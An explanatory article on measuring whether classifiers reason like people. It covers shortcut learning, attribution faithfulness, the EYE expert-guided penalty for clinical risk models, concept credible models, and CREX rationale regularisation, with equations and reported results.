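# Model credibility: measuring whether a classifier reasons the way people do

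## What it means for a classifier to reason as people do

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as an image, a text or a patient record, to one of a set of classes. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, but this procedure does not specify which features of the input should lead to the answer. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. Credibility is a separate property, the degree to which a model's reasons for its predictions agree with human common sense or expert knowledge. It matters because a model that is right for reasons people would find odd may make mistakes when conditions change.

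*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses many small patches of an image into one long list of numbers and applies a linear model to it. The two performed almost equally well on the class "horse". The network had an average precision (a score for how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all others) of 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to use it. When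 the tag was erased from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled the picture "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label it "horse".

Test scores could not reveal the reliance on tags, because the test pictures came from the same collection and carried the same tags. The comparison also does not show that the neural network is credible for every class, since credibility can differ between classes within the same model. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that preprocessing adds at the borders to make a picture square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

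A feature like the tag is a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but people would not accept it as a reason for the label. Researchers also call reliance on such features the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a medical example, a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the state of the lungs.

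Shortcuts still turn up in datasets that medical researchers use. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech, in one condition using only the silent stretches. One collection, TORGO, holds recordings of fifteen people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by impaired muscle control. With one standard set of acoustic features, the F1 score on TORGO was 0.90 for silence alone and 0.82 for full recordings. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms; 1 is perfect.) On a Parkinson's collection, the score was lower for silence (0.59) than for full recordings (0.74), so the strength of the shortcut varies considerably between datasets.

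### Attributions, rationales and adversarial examples

To compare a model's reasons with a person's, researchers need a record of both. For the model, they usually use an *attribution*, which scores each input feature by its influence on a prediction. For images, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, over the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output f(x) and works backwards through the model, dividing the output at each step among the parts that contributed to it, until every pixel p has a share Rₚ. The shares add up to the output, so Σ Rₚ = f(x). For the person, the record is a *rationale*, the words or regions that someone marks to justify a label.

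Researchers can also change the input and see whether the answer changes, as with the erased tag. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that a person's answer would stay the same, but the model's changes. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a classic case in which faint noise on a picture of a panda changes the model's answer to "gibbon". Formally, a model F resists such changes at an input x, or is ε-locally robust there, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε caps it. With p = ∞, for example, no single pixel value may change by more than ε.

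*Adversarial robustness* is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are changed by up to a stated size. The most common way to raise it is *adversarial training*, which adds altered inputs to the training data. This training does not prove that the model is robust, because a good score shows only that the attacks tested did not work.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An attribution is a claim about the model and may be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, how right it looks to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects what the model used.

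An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful to the classifier. For example, an edge detector run on a photograph of a dog traces the dog's outline, which looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "dog". But an edge detector is a fixed formula that doesn't use the classifier, so it would draw the same lines for an excellent model, a model that relied on a copyright tag and a model with random weights.

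Attribution methods may highlight a feature whether or not the classifier relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. One version of the data had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, another had it on half of the pictures of each animal, and a third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Networks trained on the second version stayed near 0.89 in both cases. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all of these networks, and even for those trained without watermarks. Whether a test picture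 had a watermark accounted for over 45% of the variation in that region's importance, while the watermark's role in training accounted for at most 3%. Anyone auditing the heatmaps would have concluded that all the networks relied on the watermark, when most did not.

Clark and colleagues considered whether heatmaps that highlight a watermark might be faithful, since a good model may need to detect a watermark in order to discount it. If that were the explanation, there should be a clear difference between networks trained with watermarks and networks trained without them, but the difference was marginal.

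The tested methods included layer-wise relevance propagation, with the same parameters as in the horse study. The horse heatmap alone is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2019. The experiment with erased and pasted tags is unaffected because it compares the classifier's answers and doesn't use a heatmap.

That experiment also shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. The heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier was brightest over the tag, and the altered pictures confirmed that the tag drove the answer, but the tag looks absurd as a reason for "horse". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility in systems that translate a model's internal activity into text and then rebuild the activity from the text. Such a system could drift into a private code, with text that carries the information perfectly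 but that no person could read.

Credibility involves both the faithfulness of an explanation and its plausibility. If a heatmap is faithful but looks wrong, the classifier's reason is wrong. If nobody has checked faithfulness, a match or mismatch with human expectations may come from either the model or the explanation method. For this reason, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns about metrics that compare explanations with prior knowledge. That knowledge is independent of the model, so these metrics can give a low score to an explanation that is accurate but strange.

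Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems realistic.

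### Two meanings of "credibility"

The word "credibility" has two largely unrelated uses in machine learning. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) use it in *Learning Credible Models* to mean conformity to human knowledge. They were predicting patient risk, where physicians may distrust a model whose reasons contradict established medicine. They call a model credible if its reasons agree at least partly with well-established domain knowledge and it predicts no worse than the alternatives, and they define this formally for linear models. They write that "interpretability does not imply credibility", because a model's reasons can be visible and still be bad. They want the model to follow experts only where the data support the experts' views, and they concede that the definition is subjective.

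In its other use, credibility means statistical support for a single prediction. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) takes a trained neural network and a new input. At each layer, it finds the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's and counts those whose labels differ from the prediction. A high count means that the training data give the prediction little support. Conformal prediction, a statistical framework, then yields two numbers: *confidence*, the likelihood that the prediction is correct given the training set, and *credibility*, the relevance of the training set to the prediction. On geometrically transformed images and on classes absent from training, credibility was below 10%, while an ordinary network's estimate was 20% to 50%.

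*Trust but Verify* (Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2020) measures credibility without training data. It gives each class k a credibility cₖ = −ℓₖ(φ(x)), where φ(x) is the model's output for the input x and ℓₖ is a loss that penalizes poor fit to class k. A better fit brings cₖ closer to zero. Because the output for the raw input may be unreliable, the method first moves x to a nearby input x* that fits the classes better overall, stopping where a further gain in fit would no longer outweigh the added distance. This implies ‖x* − x‖² ≤ ‖c‖² − ‖c*‖², where c and c* collect the credibilities before and after the move and the norms on the right may weight some classes more than others.

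Neither calculation uses human judgments about reasons. If a neural network had learned to recognise horses by the tag, a new tagged picture would probably lie close to the tagged horses from training. Its neighbours would carry the label "horse", so Papernot and McDaniel's method would give the prediction high credibility, even though no person would accept the reason behind it. Conversely, a risk model with sound medical reasons may get low credibility for a patient unlike any in its records. From here on, credibility means agreement with human knowledge.

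Two related terms are close in meaning to credibility. One is *conceptual soundness*, which Mangal and colleagues define as a model's tendency to use high-level features that people recognise as appropriate for explaining its inferences. Their example is a classifier that has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs and so mistakes a cat beside a ball for a dog. Tennis balls may often appear with dogs in the training pictures, but a person wouldn't look for a ball to decide whether an animal is a dog. Conceptual soundness is nearly the same as credibility, apart from the further claim that soundness requires adversarial robustness.

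Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, draw finer distinctions for models that consist of if-then rules. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but has no justification. Justifiability and acceptance can also differ. Users gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to a rule that required at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations, although a correlation of that kind is quite reasonable.

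Credibility is closer to justifiability than to acceptance, and acceptance seems the less reliable standard. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people and found no sign that people prefer shorter rules. In two of the four domains, people tended to prefer longer ones. The researchers relate this result to known cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which a more detailed description seems more probable than a less detailed one.

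### The choices behind a measure

Credibility has no standard definition, and researchers use related terms inconsistently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that the field has no agreed strategy for evaluating explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) states that researchers give the same criterion different names and use different criteria interchangeably. For example, Fürnkranz and colleagues use "comprehensibility" to mean that people can apply a model correctly, whereas *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists work in which it means that an explanation resembles the rationale a human expert would choose. It is safer to ignore a measure's name and ask whose judgment serves as the reference, which part of the model the researchers compare with it, and how they score the agreement.

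The human reference may come from established expertise, as with the clinical risk factors in Wang and colleagues' work, or from ordinary people. Fürnkranz and colleagues paid online participants and told them they need not check whether the rules were correct, because the researchers wanted their impressions. Agreement with such impressions is weak evidence that a specialist would approve of the classifier.

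Researchers can read a linear model's reasons from the weight it gives each feature. They can't do this with a deep network, so they either use attributions, which may not faithfully reflect how the network reached its answer, or look only at how its answers change when they alter the inputs. The second method avoids explanations but tests only the features that somebody thought to alter. In the horse case, researchers used both methods, forming the suspicion from the heatmap and confirming it with altered pictures.

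Scoring rules differ as well. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that process graphs, compares attributions with the words that people marked as rationales in film reviews. Suppose a reader marks four words and the attribution selects five, including three of the reader's four. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. For graded attributions, *BAGEL* uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every cut-off between selected and unselected words. Rathee and colleagues call the result plausibility and treat it as a property of the model. They reject the term "accuracy" because an explanation can match the human rationale without reflecting the model's own reasoning.

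## Risk models that agree with medical knowledge

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier formal study of credibility. They worked with linear models because people can read a model's reasons directly from its weights. A linear model multiplies each feature of a patient's record by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk.

When features are correlated, a model's weights can reflect bad reasoning even if its predictions are accurate. Suppose age raises the risk of an infection, and nearly all the older patients in a hospital stay on the same ward. A model can predict the infection from age, from the ward or from a mixture of the two with almost the same accuracy, so the data aren't enough to determine which model is best. Researchers call this underspecification. Wang (2022), in *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, proposes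 using expert knowledge to choose among models that perform equally well in testing but may perform differently in use.

### The definition

Let D be the set of all features and K the subset that experts know or believe to be important. Let C be a group of correlated features that are relevant to the outcome. A linear model is credible if it meets two constraints:

- *Structure:* within each group C, the weights are dense on the features in K, so that the known features share the weight, and sparse on the rest, so that most of the others have a weight of zero.
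- *Performance:* the model predicts about as well as linear models trained with other regularization penalties. (A regularization penalty is an extra cost on large weights, which discourages a model from fitting accidents of the training data.)

The structure constraint covers only relevant groups, so if experts list features that turn out to have no bearing on the outcome, a credible model should drop them. The definition also ignores the direction of an effect, so a model that treated a known risk factor as protective could meet both constraints, although a doctor would find it bizarre.

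### The EYE penalty

Training minimises L(θ, X, y) + nλJ(θ, r) over the weights θ. X contains the features of n patients, y contains their outcomes, L is the prediction error, J is the penalty and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty's strength. The list r has one entry per feature, which is 1 if experts know the feature is important and 0 if not.

Standard penalties make no use of r. LASSO adds up the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. Ridge adds up their squares, which spreads weight across correlated features. An obvious way to get a credible model is to apply ridge to the known features and LASSO to the others. Wang and colleagues call this the naive penalty:

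q(θ) = (1 − β)‖r ⊙ θ‖₂² + 2β‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so r ⊙ θ keeps the weights of the known features and replaces the others with zero, while (1 − r) ⊙ θ does the reverse. ‖·‖₂² is the sum of squares, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

When two features are identical for every patient, one known with weight k and one unknown with weight u, the predictions depend only on the total k + u. With β = 0.5, the naive penalty is 0.5k² + u. If the total is 3, the penalty is 4.5 with all the weight on the known feature and 3 with all of it on the unknown one. The minimum is 2.5, at k = 1 and u = 2, so the unknown feature, which has no expert support, gets two thirds of the weight.

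This happens because a squared penalty rises faster as the weight grows. Once k passes 1, adding weight to the known feature increases the penalty more than adding it to the unknown one. With a total of 10, the solution would be k = 1 and u = 9. Weaker regularization allows larger weights, so it makes the model less credible. The turning point is k = β/(1 − β), so raising β increases it, but a large enough total will still pass it.

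The penalty that Wang and colleagues propose instead is called EYE, for "expert yielded estimates":

eye(θ) = ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁ + √(‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁² + ‖r ⊙ θ‖₂²)

In the example, this penalty is u + √(u² + k²). It equals 3 with all the weight on the known feature, 6 with all of it on the unknown one, and about 4.24 at the naive solution, so the known feature gets all the weight. Doubling both weights doubles the penalty, so the result is the same for any total. The LASSO penalty is 3 however the weight is divided, so it doesn't favor any split, while ridge divides the weight evenly, 1.5 each.

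The EYE penalty comes from a single contour of the naive penalty. With β = 0.5, the pairs that satisfy 0.5k² + u = 0.5 form a curve that meets the k axis at k = 1 with a slope of −1. Predictions don't change along the line k + u = constant, which has the same slope, so the line touches the curve exactly where the unknown feature has no weight. The penalty for any pair (k, u) is the factor t by which this curve must be scaled to reach that pair, so 0.5(k/t)² + u/t = 0.5. Rearranging gives t² − 2ut − k² = 0, and the positive solution is t = u + √(u² + k²). A flatter slope would also select the known feature, but with a stronger bias towards the experts, so Wang and colleagues kept −1.

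For least-squares regression, EYE provably gives equal weights to known features that are perfectly correlated. If a group of correlated features contains no known ones, EYE behaves like LASSO and keeps the weights sparse.

### Measuring the agreement

With only two features, Wang and colleagues measure credibility as log |θ_K / θ_{D∖K}|, the logarithm of the known feature's weight relative to the unknown one's. For larger groups of correlated features, they rescale the absolute weights so that they add up to 1, do the same to r, and compare the two with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

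symKL(θ′, r′) = ½[KL(θ′‖r′) + KL(r′‖θ′)]

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, so lower values mean higher credibility. For a relevant group without known features, the model's weights are compared with the nearest distribution that puts all the weight on one feature. The score depends only on the relative weights within a group. A model can give a whole group weights close to zero and still score well, so using the measure doesn't require assuming that the experts are right about the group's importance.

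Real data don't come with true weights or neat groups, so the researchers rank all features by absolute weight and calculate the ranking's average precision against the experts' list. If the experts listed two features and those features ranked first and fourth, the precision would be 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75.

Wang and colleagues first tested the penalties on synthetic data. With two identical features and 100 data points, the naive penalty failed to favour the known feature reliably when β was below 0.8. Above 0.8, it was considerably less accurate than EYE under strong regularization. Another experiment used ten groups of thirty features, half of them known, with correlations from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, EYE's weights came closest to the experts' list, while LASSO's moved further from it. EYE also did best in groups of ten identical features,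 whether some or all were known, and LASSO matched it when none were. In the experiments that compared EYE with the established penalties, they found no significant differences in AUROC.

### Two patient-risk tasks

The larger of the two real tasks was to predict which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a serious gut infection. The data covered 143,602 adult stays at a US hospital between 2010 and 2015, and patients were diagnosed with the infection in 1.09% of them. The models updated each patient's risk every 24 hours from 4,739 yes-or-no variables. Infectious disease experts drew on the literature to identify 264 of these as known risk factors. Wang and colleagues tested the models on the most recent year of data, which they had kept out of training.

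The other task was to predict deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data covered 4,000 patients in a public PhysioNet dataset and had 130 features. The experts' list consisted of age and the 15 variables of SAPS-I, an established score for the risk of death in intensive care.

| Model | *C. difficile*: average precision | *C. difficile*: AUROC | Intensive care: average precision | Intensive care: AUROC |
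|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| Experts' features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

The weighted penalties also use the experts' list, penalising unlisted features up to three times as heavily as listed ones. Elastic net combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. A model restricted to the experts' features has an average precision of 1 by construction.

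On the infection task, EYE's average precision was about six times that of the next best penalty. The other penalties ranked known risk factors no better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.06 because 264 of the 4,739 variables are on the list. EYE's AUROC was 0.015 below the best. Wang and colleagues regard this as on par, but some hospitals might disagree, since small gains can matter in this field.

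The researchers scored EYE against the same list they had used to train it, so its high average precision is less impressive than it looks. The results show that the penalty makes the model favor the listed risk factors with little loss in predictive performance, but not that the data independently support the experts. The researchers also didn't ask doctors whether they would trust the model more.

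Average precision also treats near-duplicate features as different reasons. In the intensive care data, the listed features include the most abnormal reading of a measurement on the first day, but its highest and lowest readings over two days are separate, unlisted features. A LASSO model that used the highest reading would lose credit, though a doctor would probably consider both the same reason.

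### When the experts are wrong

Experts can overlook useful features. The model restricted to the features they listed had an AUROC of only 0.598 on the infection task, so much of the useful information lay outside their list. EYE could still use that information because it penalizes unlisted features without excluding them.

Experts may also list features that don't matter. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues generated groups of highly correlated features and drew each group's importance at random, so the experts' list might include features from a group with almost no effect. Averaged over 100 runs, EYE's total divergence from the list was 0.442, compared with 0.929 for weighted LASSO and 2.483 for LASSO. The models trained with each penalty all had AUROCs of about 0.90.

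This is an easy test because, within each group, the simulation always gave the true effect to the features that the experts had listed. The experts could be wrong about whether a group mattered, but never about which of its features did. A harder case would reverse the labels in the earlier example, so that the experts endorse the ward when age is the real cause. EYE would still put all the weight on the ward, because the two features predict equally well in the training data. Ordinary test data would not reveal the mistake, which would show only when the hospital moved patients between wards.

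The shuffled list in the table is a more demanding test, since it replaces the experts' choices with random ones. On the infection task, the average precision fell to 0.031 while the AUROC barely changed, which suggests that the model followed the data rather than the bad advice. On the intensive care task, the average precision stayed at 0.589. Wang and colleagues suspect that the listed and unlisted features were so highly correlated that the data supported either set. They do not state whether they scored this model against the true list or the shuffled one. If they used the shuffled one, the model followed random advice quite closely and lost about 0.02 in AUROC. EYE protects against bad expert advice when the data contradict it, but offers little protection when the data do not favor either set of features.

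### From patient records to images

The definition covers linear models and one form of expert knowledge, a list of important features. A list like this works for a table of patient data but not for a photograph. As Wang's dissertation points out, a bird expert can easily say that a species has a red beak but would struggle to name the pixels that matter.

In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) applied expert knowledge to concepts rather than input features. They started from the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human concepts such as beak colour and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. This blocks many shortcuts but discards anything the experts didn't name. For example, an earlier network had learned that a saber-sheath trachea, a narrowing of the windpipe, helps to identify flare-ups of chronic lung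 disease, but most clinicians asked for relevant features would mention over-inflated lungs and miss the trachea.

Their preferred method, CCM EYE, combines both sources of information. Its output is θₓᵀfₓ(x) + θ_cᵀf_c(x), where f_c(x) holds the known concepts extracted from an image x and fₓ(x) holds the features that an ordinary network has learned. The EYE penalty then treats the concepts as known and the network's features as unknown:

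J = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

The researchers choose the largest λ that doesn't make the model significantly less accurate than an ordinary network on validation data. The method assumes that the shortcut doesn't affect the concepts and that it adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are available. Nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is.

They tested the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, after adding visual noise whose level was correlated with the species. On test pictures with the same noise pattern, CCM EYE was 76.0% accurate and an ordinary network 75.7%. On clean pictures, the ordinary network fell to 55.8%, while CCM EYE reached 75.2%. The concept bottleneck model did not depend on the noise but reached only 72.8% on clean pictures. A network given both the concepts and the image, but no EYE penalty, reached 69.7%, so the penalty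 accounts for a good part of the protection against the noise.

The advantage remained when the researchers moderately violated the assumptions, for instance by replacing many of the concepts with random numbers. It disappeared only in extreme cases, such as when they replaced all the concepts.

Their chest X-ray experiment is closer to clinical use but tests credibility less directly. The task was to detect pulmonary edema, excess fluid in the lungs, and the artificial shortcut was the patient's sex. As concepts, they used 2,048 numbers from the last layer of a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, because heart disease often leads to edema. CCM EYE did better than the alternatives as they varied the correlation between sex and edema in the test data, although every method got worse when the correlation reversed. But the only expert knowledge here is that the two conditions are related.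 No doctor had checked what the 2,048 numbers represent, so the result is evidence of robustness to a shortcut but provides little evidence about whether the model reasons like a doctor.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be highly accurate with low-quality concepts, even when its designers fix the rule that leads from concepts to labels. For example, a unit called "beak colour" might not track beak colour. According to *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* (2025), the shortcut can survive the deletion of a bad concept if the part of the model that extracts the concepts is incomplete or mixes them together.

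### When the penalty fails

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tested EYE alongside LASSO, ridge and a penalty based on causal effects. The synthetic outcome depended on two known concepts and two unknown ones. The data also included a shortcut that was informative in training and random in testing. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known concepts, all the penalties removed it. When it was also correlated with the unknown concepts, EYE, LASSO and ridge made the model depend on the shortcut more than it would have without a penalty.

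This happens because EYE classifies features only as known or unknown. A shortcut and a genuine cause that medicine has not yet discovered both count as unknown, so the penalty cannot distinguish them. If one shortcut carries the same information as two genuine causes, a penalty that rewards sparse weights may favour the shortcut.

This is consistent with the bird results. In the main bird experiment, the known concepts already contained all the useful information in the noise level. In the case where EYE failed, the shortcut contained information about the unknown concepts, which breaks the second assumption of Wang, Jabbour and colleagues. EYE therefore helps most when expert knowledge already covers nearly all the useful information in the shortcut.

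Only the causal penalty worked in the harder cases, but Hong and colleagues had specified in advance which feature was the shortcut by setting its causal effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1. In practice, someone would have to estimate those effects. Hong and colleagues also found that the penalties stopped working in a small neural network when applied to its first layer, even for the shortcut that linear models handled easily. CCM EYE avoids this problem because it applies the penalty only to a final linear layer.

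### Holding models to published evidence

Other researchers give medical knowledge more authority than EYE does, for example by letting clinicians edit a finished model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model using explainable boosting machines* (2022), clinicians inspected a model that shows each feature's effect as a separate curve. The team removed 18 curves because they were hard to interpret, reflected artefacts in the data or contradicted medical knowledge. It reported mixed results from involving clinicians in this way.

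Another option is to set limits on the model's weights before training. In *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use risk estimates from published studies to restrict each weight to a range or a direction, or leave it free if there is no good evidence. They set these limits before looking at any outcomes, and training then finds the best weights within them. Unlike EYE's list of ones and zeros, these limits rule out a model that treats a known risk factor as protective.

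Lai and colleagues built their models from 53,452 participants in a lung-screening trial at 33 US hospitals and 6,814 adults in a heart-disease study. The limits helped most when data were scarce. They raised the average AUC for predicting deaths from cardiovascular disease from 0.656 to 0.725 in models trained at a single hospital and tested at the other 32. With data from all 33 hospitals, the model with limits only matched those without them.

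Their work also suggests that data shouldn't always overrule experts. Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients at high risk of heart disease, so low cholesterol can appear dangerous in records of treated patients. When the researchers simulated a reduction in cholesterol in the heart-disease study, unconstrained machine-learning models predicted a higher risk for 46% to 100% of patients. When a rule fixed only the direction of each effect, the weight of each of six established risk factors, including total cholesterol, fell to zero in 63% to 85% of runs, because the data showed the opposite association. Keeping those factors in the model required restricting their weights to a published range.

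With the ranges in place, lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L multiplied the predicted risk of cardiovascular death by 0.865, close to the 0.86 that randomized trials found for vascular deaths. Some of that agreement is built in, since the ranges come from published research. If that research contained an error, the rigid ranges would preserve it, whereas EYE would allow the data to correct it.

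## Text classifiers compared with human rationales

EYE needs one list of features that matter for every patient. Nobody can write such a list for text, because the words that justify a label change from one text to the next. For example, "slow" is a complaint about a film but can be praise for a recipe. Researchers therefore collect a separate rationale for each text and compare it with the classifier's attribution.

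In *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) apply Wang and colleagues' idea of credibility to deep networks by measuring how closely the explanation of each prediction agrees with a human rationale. Their training method, CREX (for "credible explanation"), is designed to increase that agreement. They describe the people who marked the rationales as experts, although the texts are film and beer reviews, which most readers could mark.

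### How CREX explains a prediction

CREX scores a word by deleting it. If f_c(x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for the text x, and x^(∖t) is the text without word t, the word's score is

s^(t,c) = f_c(x) − f_c(x^(∖t))

Take the sentence "The film is slow but warm and very funny", and suppose that a network gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.85. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

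| Word | Marked by a person | Probability without the word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | yes | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| film | no | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| warm | yes | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| slow | no | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| very | yes | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| the, is, but, and | no | 0.85 | 0 |

The score for "film" is suspicious. Perhaps reviewers in the training data who wrote "film" instead of "movie" tended to give positive reviews, and the network learned to use the word as a sign of one.

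Deleting a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the network's output may change because of the odd grammar instead of the lost meaning. Du and colleagues therefore delete short phrases. Each word's score is the average change in output over all phrases of m words that contain it. With m = 2, the score for "warm" averages the effects of deleting "but warm" and "warm and". The score for "but" therefore includes some of the effect of deleting "warm". In long documents, they delete whole sentences and score those.

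The method works for any architecture because it compares only the network's outputs. It is also differentiable, so the training program can calculate how to adjust the network's weights to change the explanation.

### The training loss

CREX minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_supv + λ₁L_rationale + λ₂L_sparse

L_supv is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the other two terms.

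L_rationale applies to texts with a rationale r, a list with 1 for each marked word and 0 for the rest. It has two parts. One penalises the network for relying on unmarked words:

g_conf = (1/C) Σ_c ‖(1 − r) ⊙ s^(:,c)‖₁

This adds up the absolute scores of the unmarked words and averages the result over the C classes. In the example, "film" and "slow" add 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Marked words add nothing, much as the LASSO part of EYE's penalty leaves out known features.

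The other part deletes all the marked words at once. The example becomes x′ = "The film is slow but and", and a network with good reasons should now be unsure of its answer:

g_unc = −|f_y(x) − f_y(x′)| − α cos(e, q)

Here y is the correct label, e holds the absolute word scores for x′, rescaled to add up to 1, and q gives every word an equal share. The loss falls when the deletion changes the prediction a lot and when no remaining word stands out. Because of the absolute value, the loss would also fall if the network became more certain after the deletion, but L_supv already pushes f_y(x) towards 1, which leaves little room for that. L_rationale is the average of g_conf + βg_unc over the texts with rationales.

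If nobody has marked a text, L_sparse penalises the scores of all its words, so that the network relies on only a few. Du and colleagues justify this by saying simpler explanations are more credible. This is doubtful as a claim about people, since Fürnkranz and colleagues found no preference for shorter rules. The penalty may still help by discouraging the network from combining many weak clues.

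### Results on film and beer reviews

Du and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which detects short runs of words; an LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a running memory; and a self-attention model, which learns how much weight to give each position. They used 1,500 film reviews for training and 200 for testing, and 4,000 beer reviews for training and 1,700 for testing. The beer reviews describe appearance, aroma and palate, but the networks had to judge only whether the verdict on appearance was positive. On average, people had marked 125 of the 794 words in a film review and 19 of the 113 in a beer review.

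The researchers measured credibility with Wang and colleagues' symmetric KL divergence between the absolute word scores and the rationale, both rescaled as before. Lower values mean higher credibility. Each cell below gives two averages over three runs, first for ordinary training and then for CREX.

| Reviews and network | Divergence | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy outside the test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
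| Film, convolutional | 2.86 → 2.24 | 93.7 → 93.8 | Kaggle 74.3 → 78.4; Polarity 60.7 → 63.2 |
| Film, LSTM | 2.67 → 2.38 | 93.2 → 94.3 | Kaggle 73.6 → 75.7; Polarity 62.6 → 63.8 |
| Film, self-attention | 2.40 → 1.91 | 94.7 → 94.5 | Kaggle 74.7 → 75.2; Polarity 64.8 → 65.7 |
| Beer, convolutional | 3.96 → 3.52 | 94.9 → 94.2 | Edited reviews 92.1 → 92.7 |
| Beer, LSTM | 3.77 → 3.54 | 94.5 → 94.8 | Edited reviews 91.5 → 92.3 |
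| Beer, self-attention | 3.73 → 3.15 | 94.3 → 94.5 | Edited reviews 91.0 → 91.2 |

Credibility improved in all six cases, while test accuracy hardly changed. The largest change in accuracy was 1.1 percentage points on the film reviews, or about two of the 200 test reviews.

The film networks did better on two other collections, Kaggle (50,000 film reviews) and Polarity (10,662 items, mostly much shorter). The largest gain was 4.1 points, for the convolutional network on Kaggle, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between that network's accuracy on Kaggle and on its own test set.

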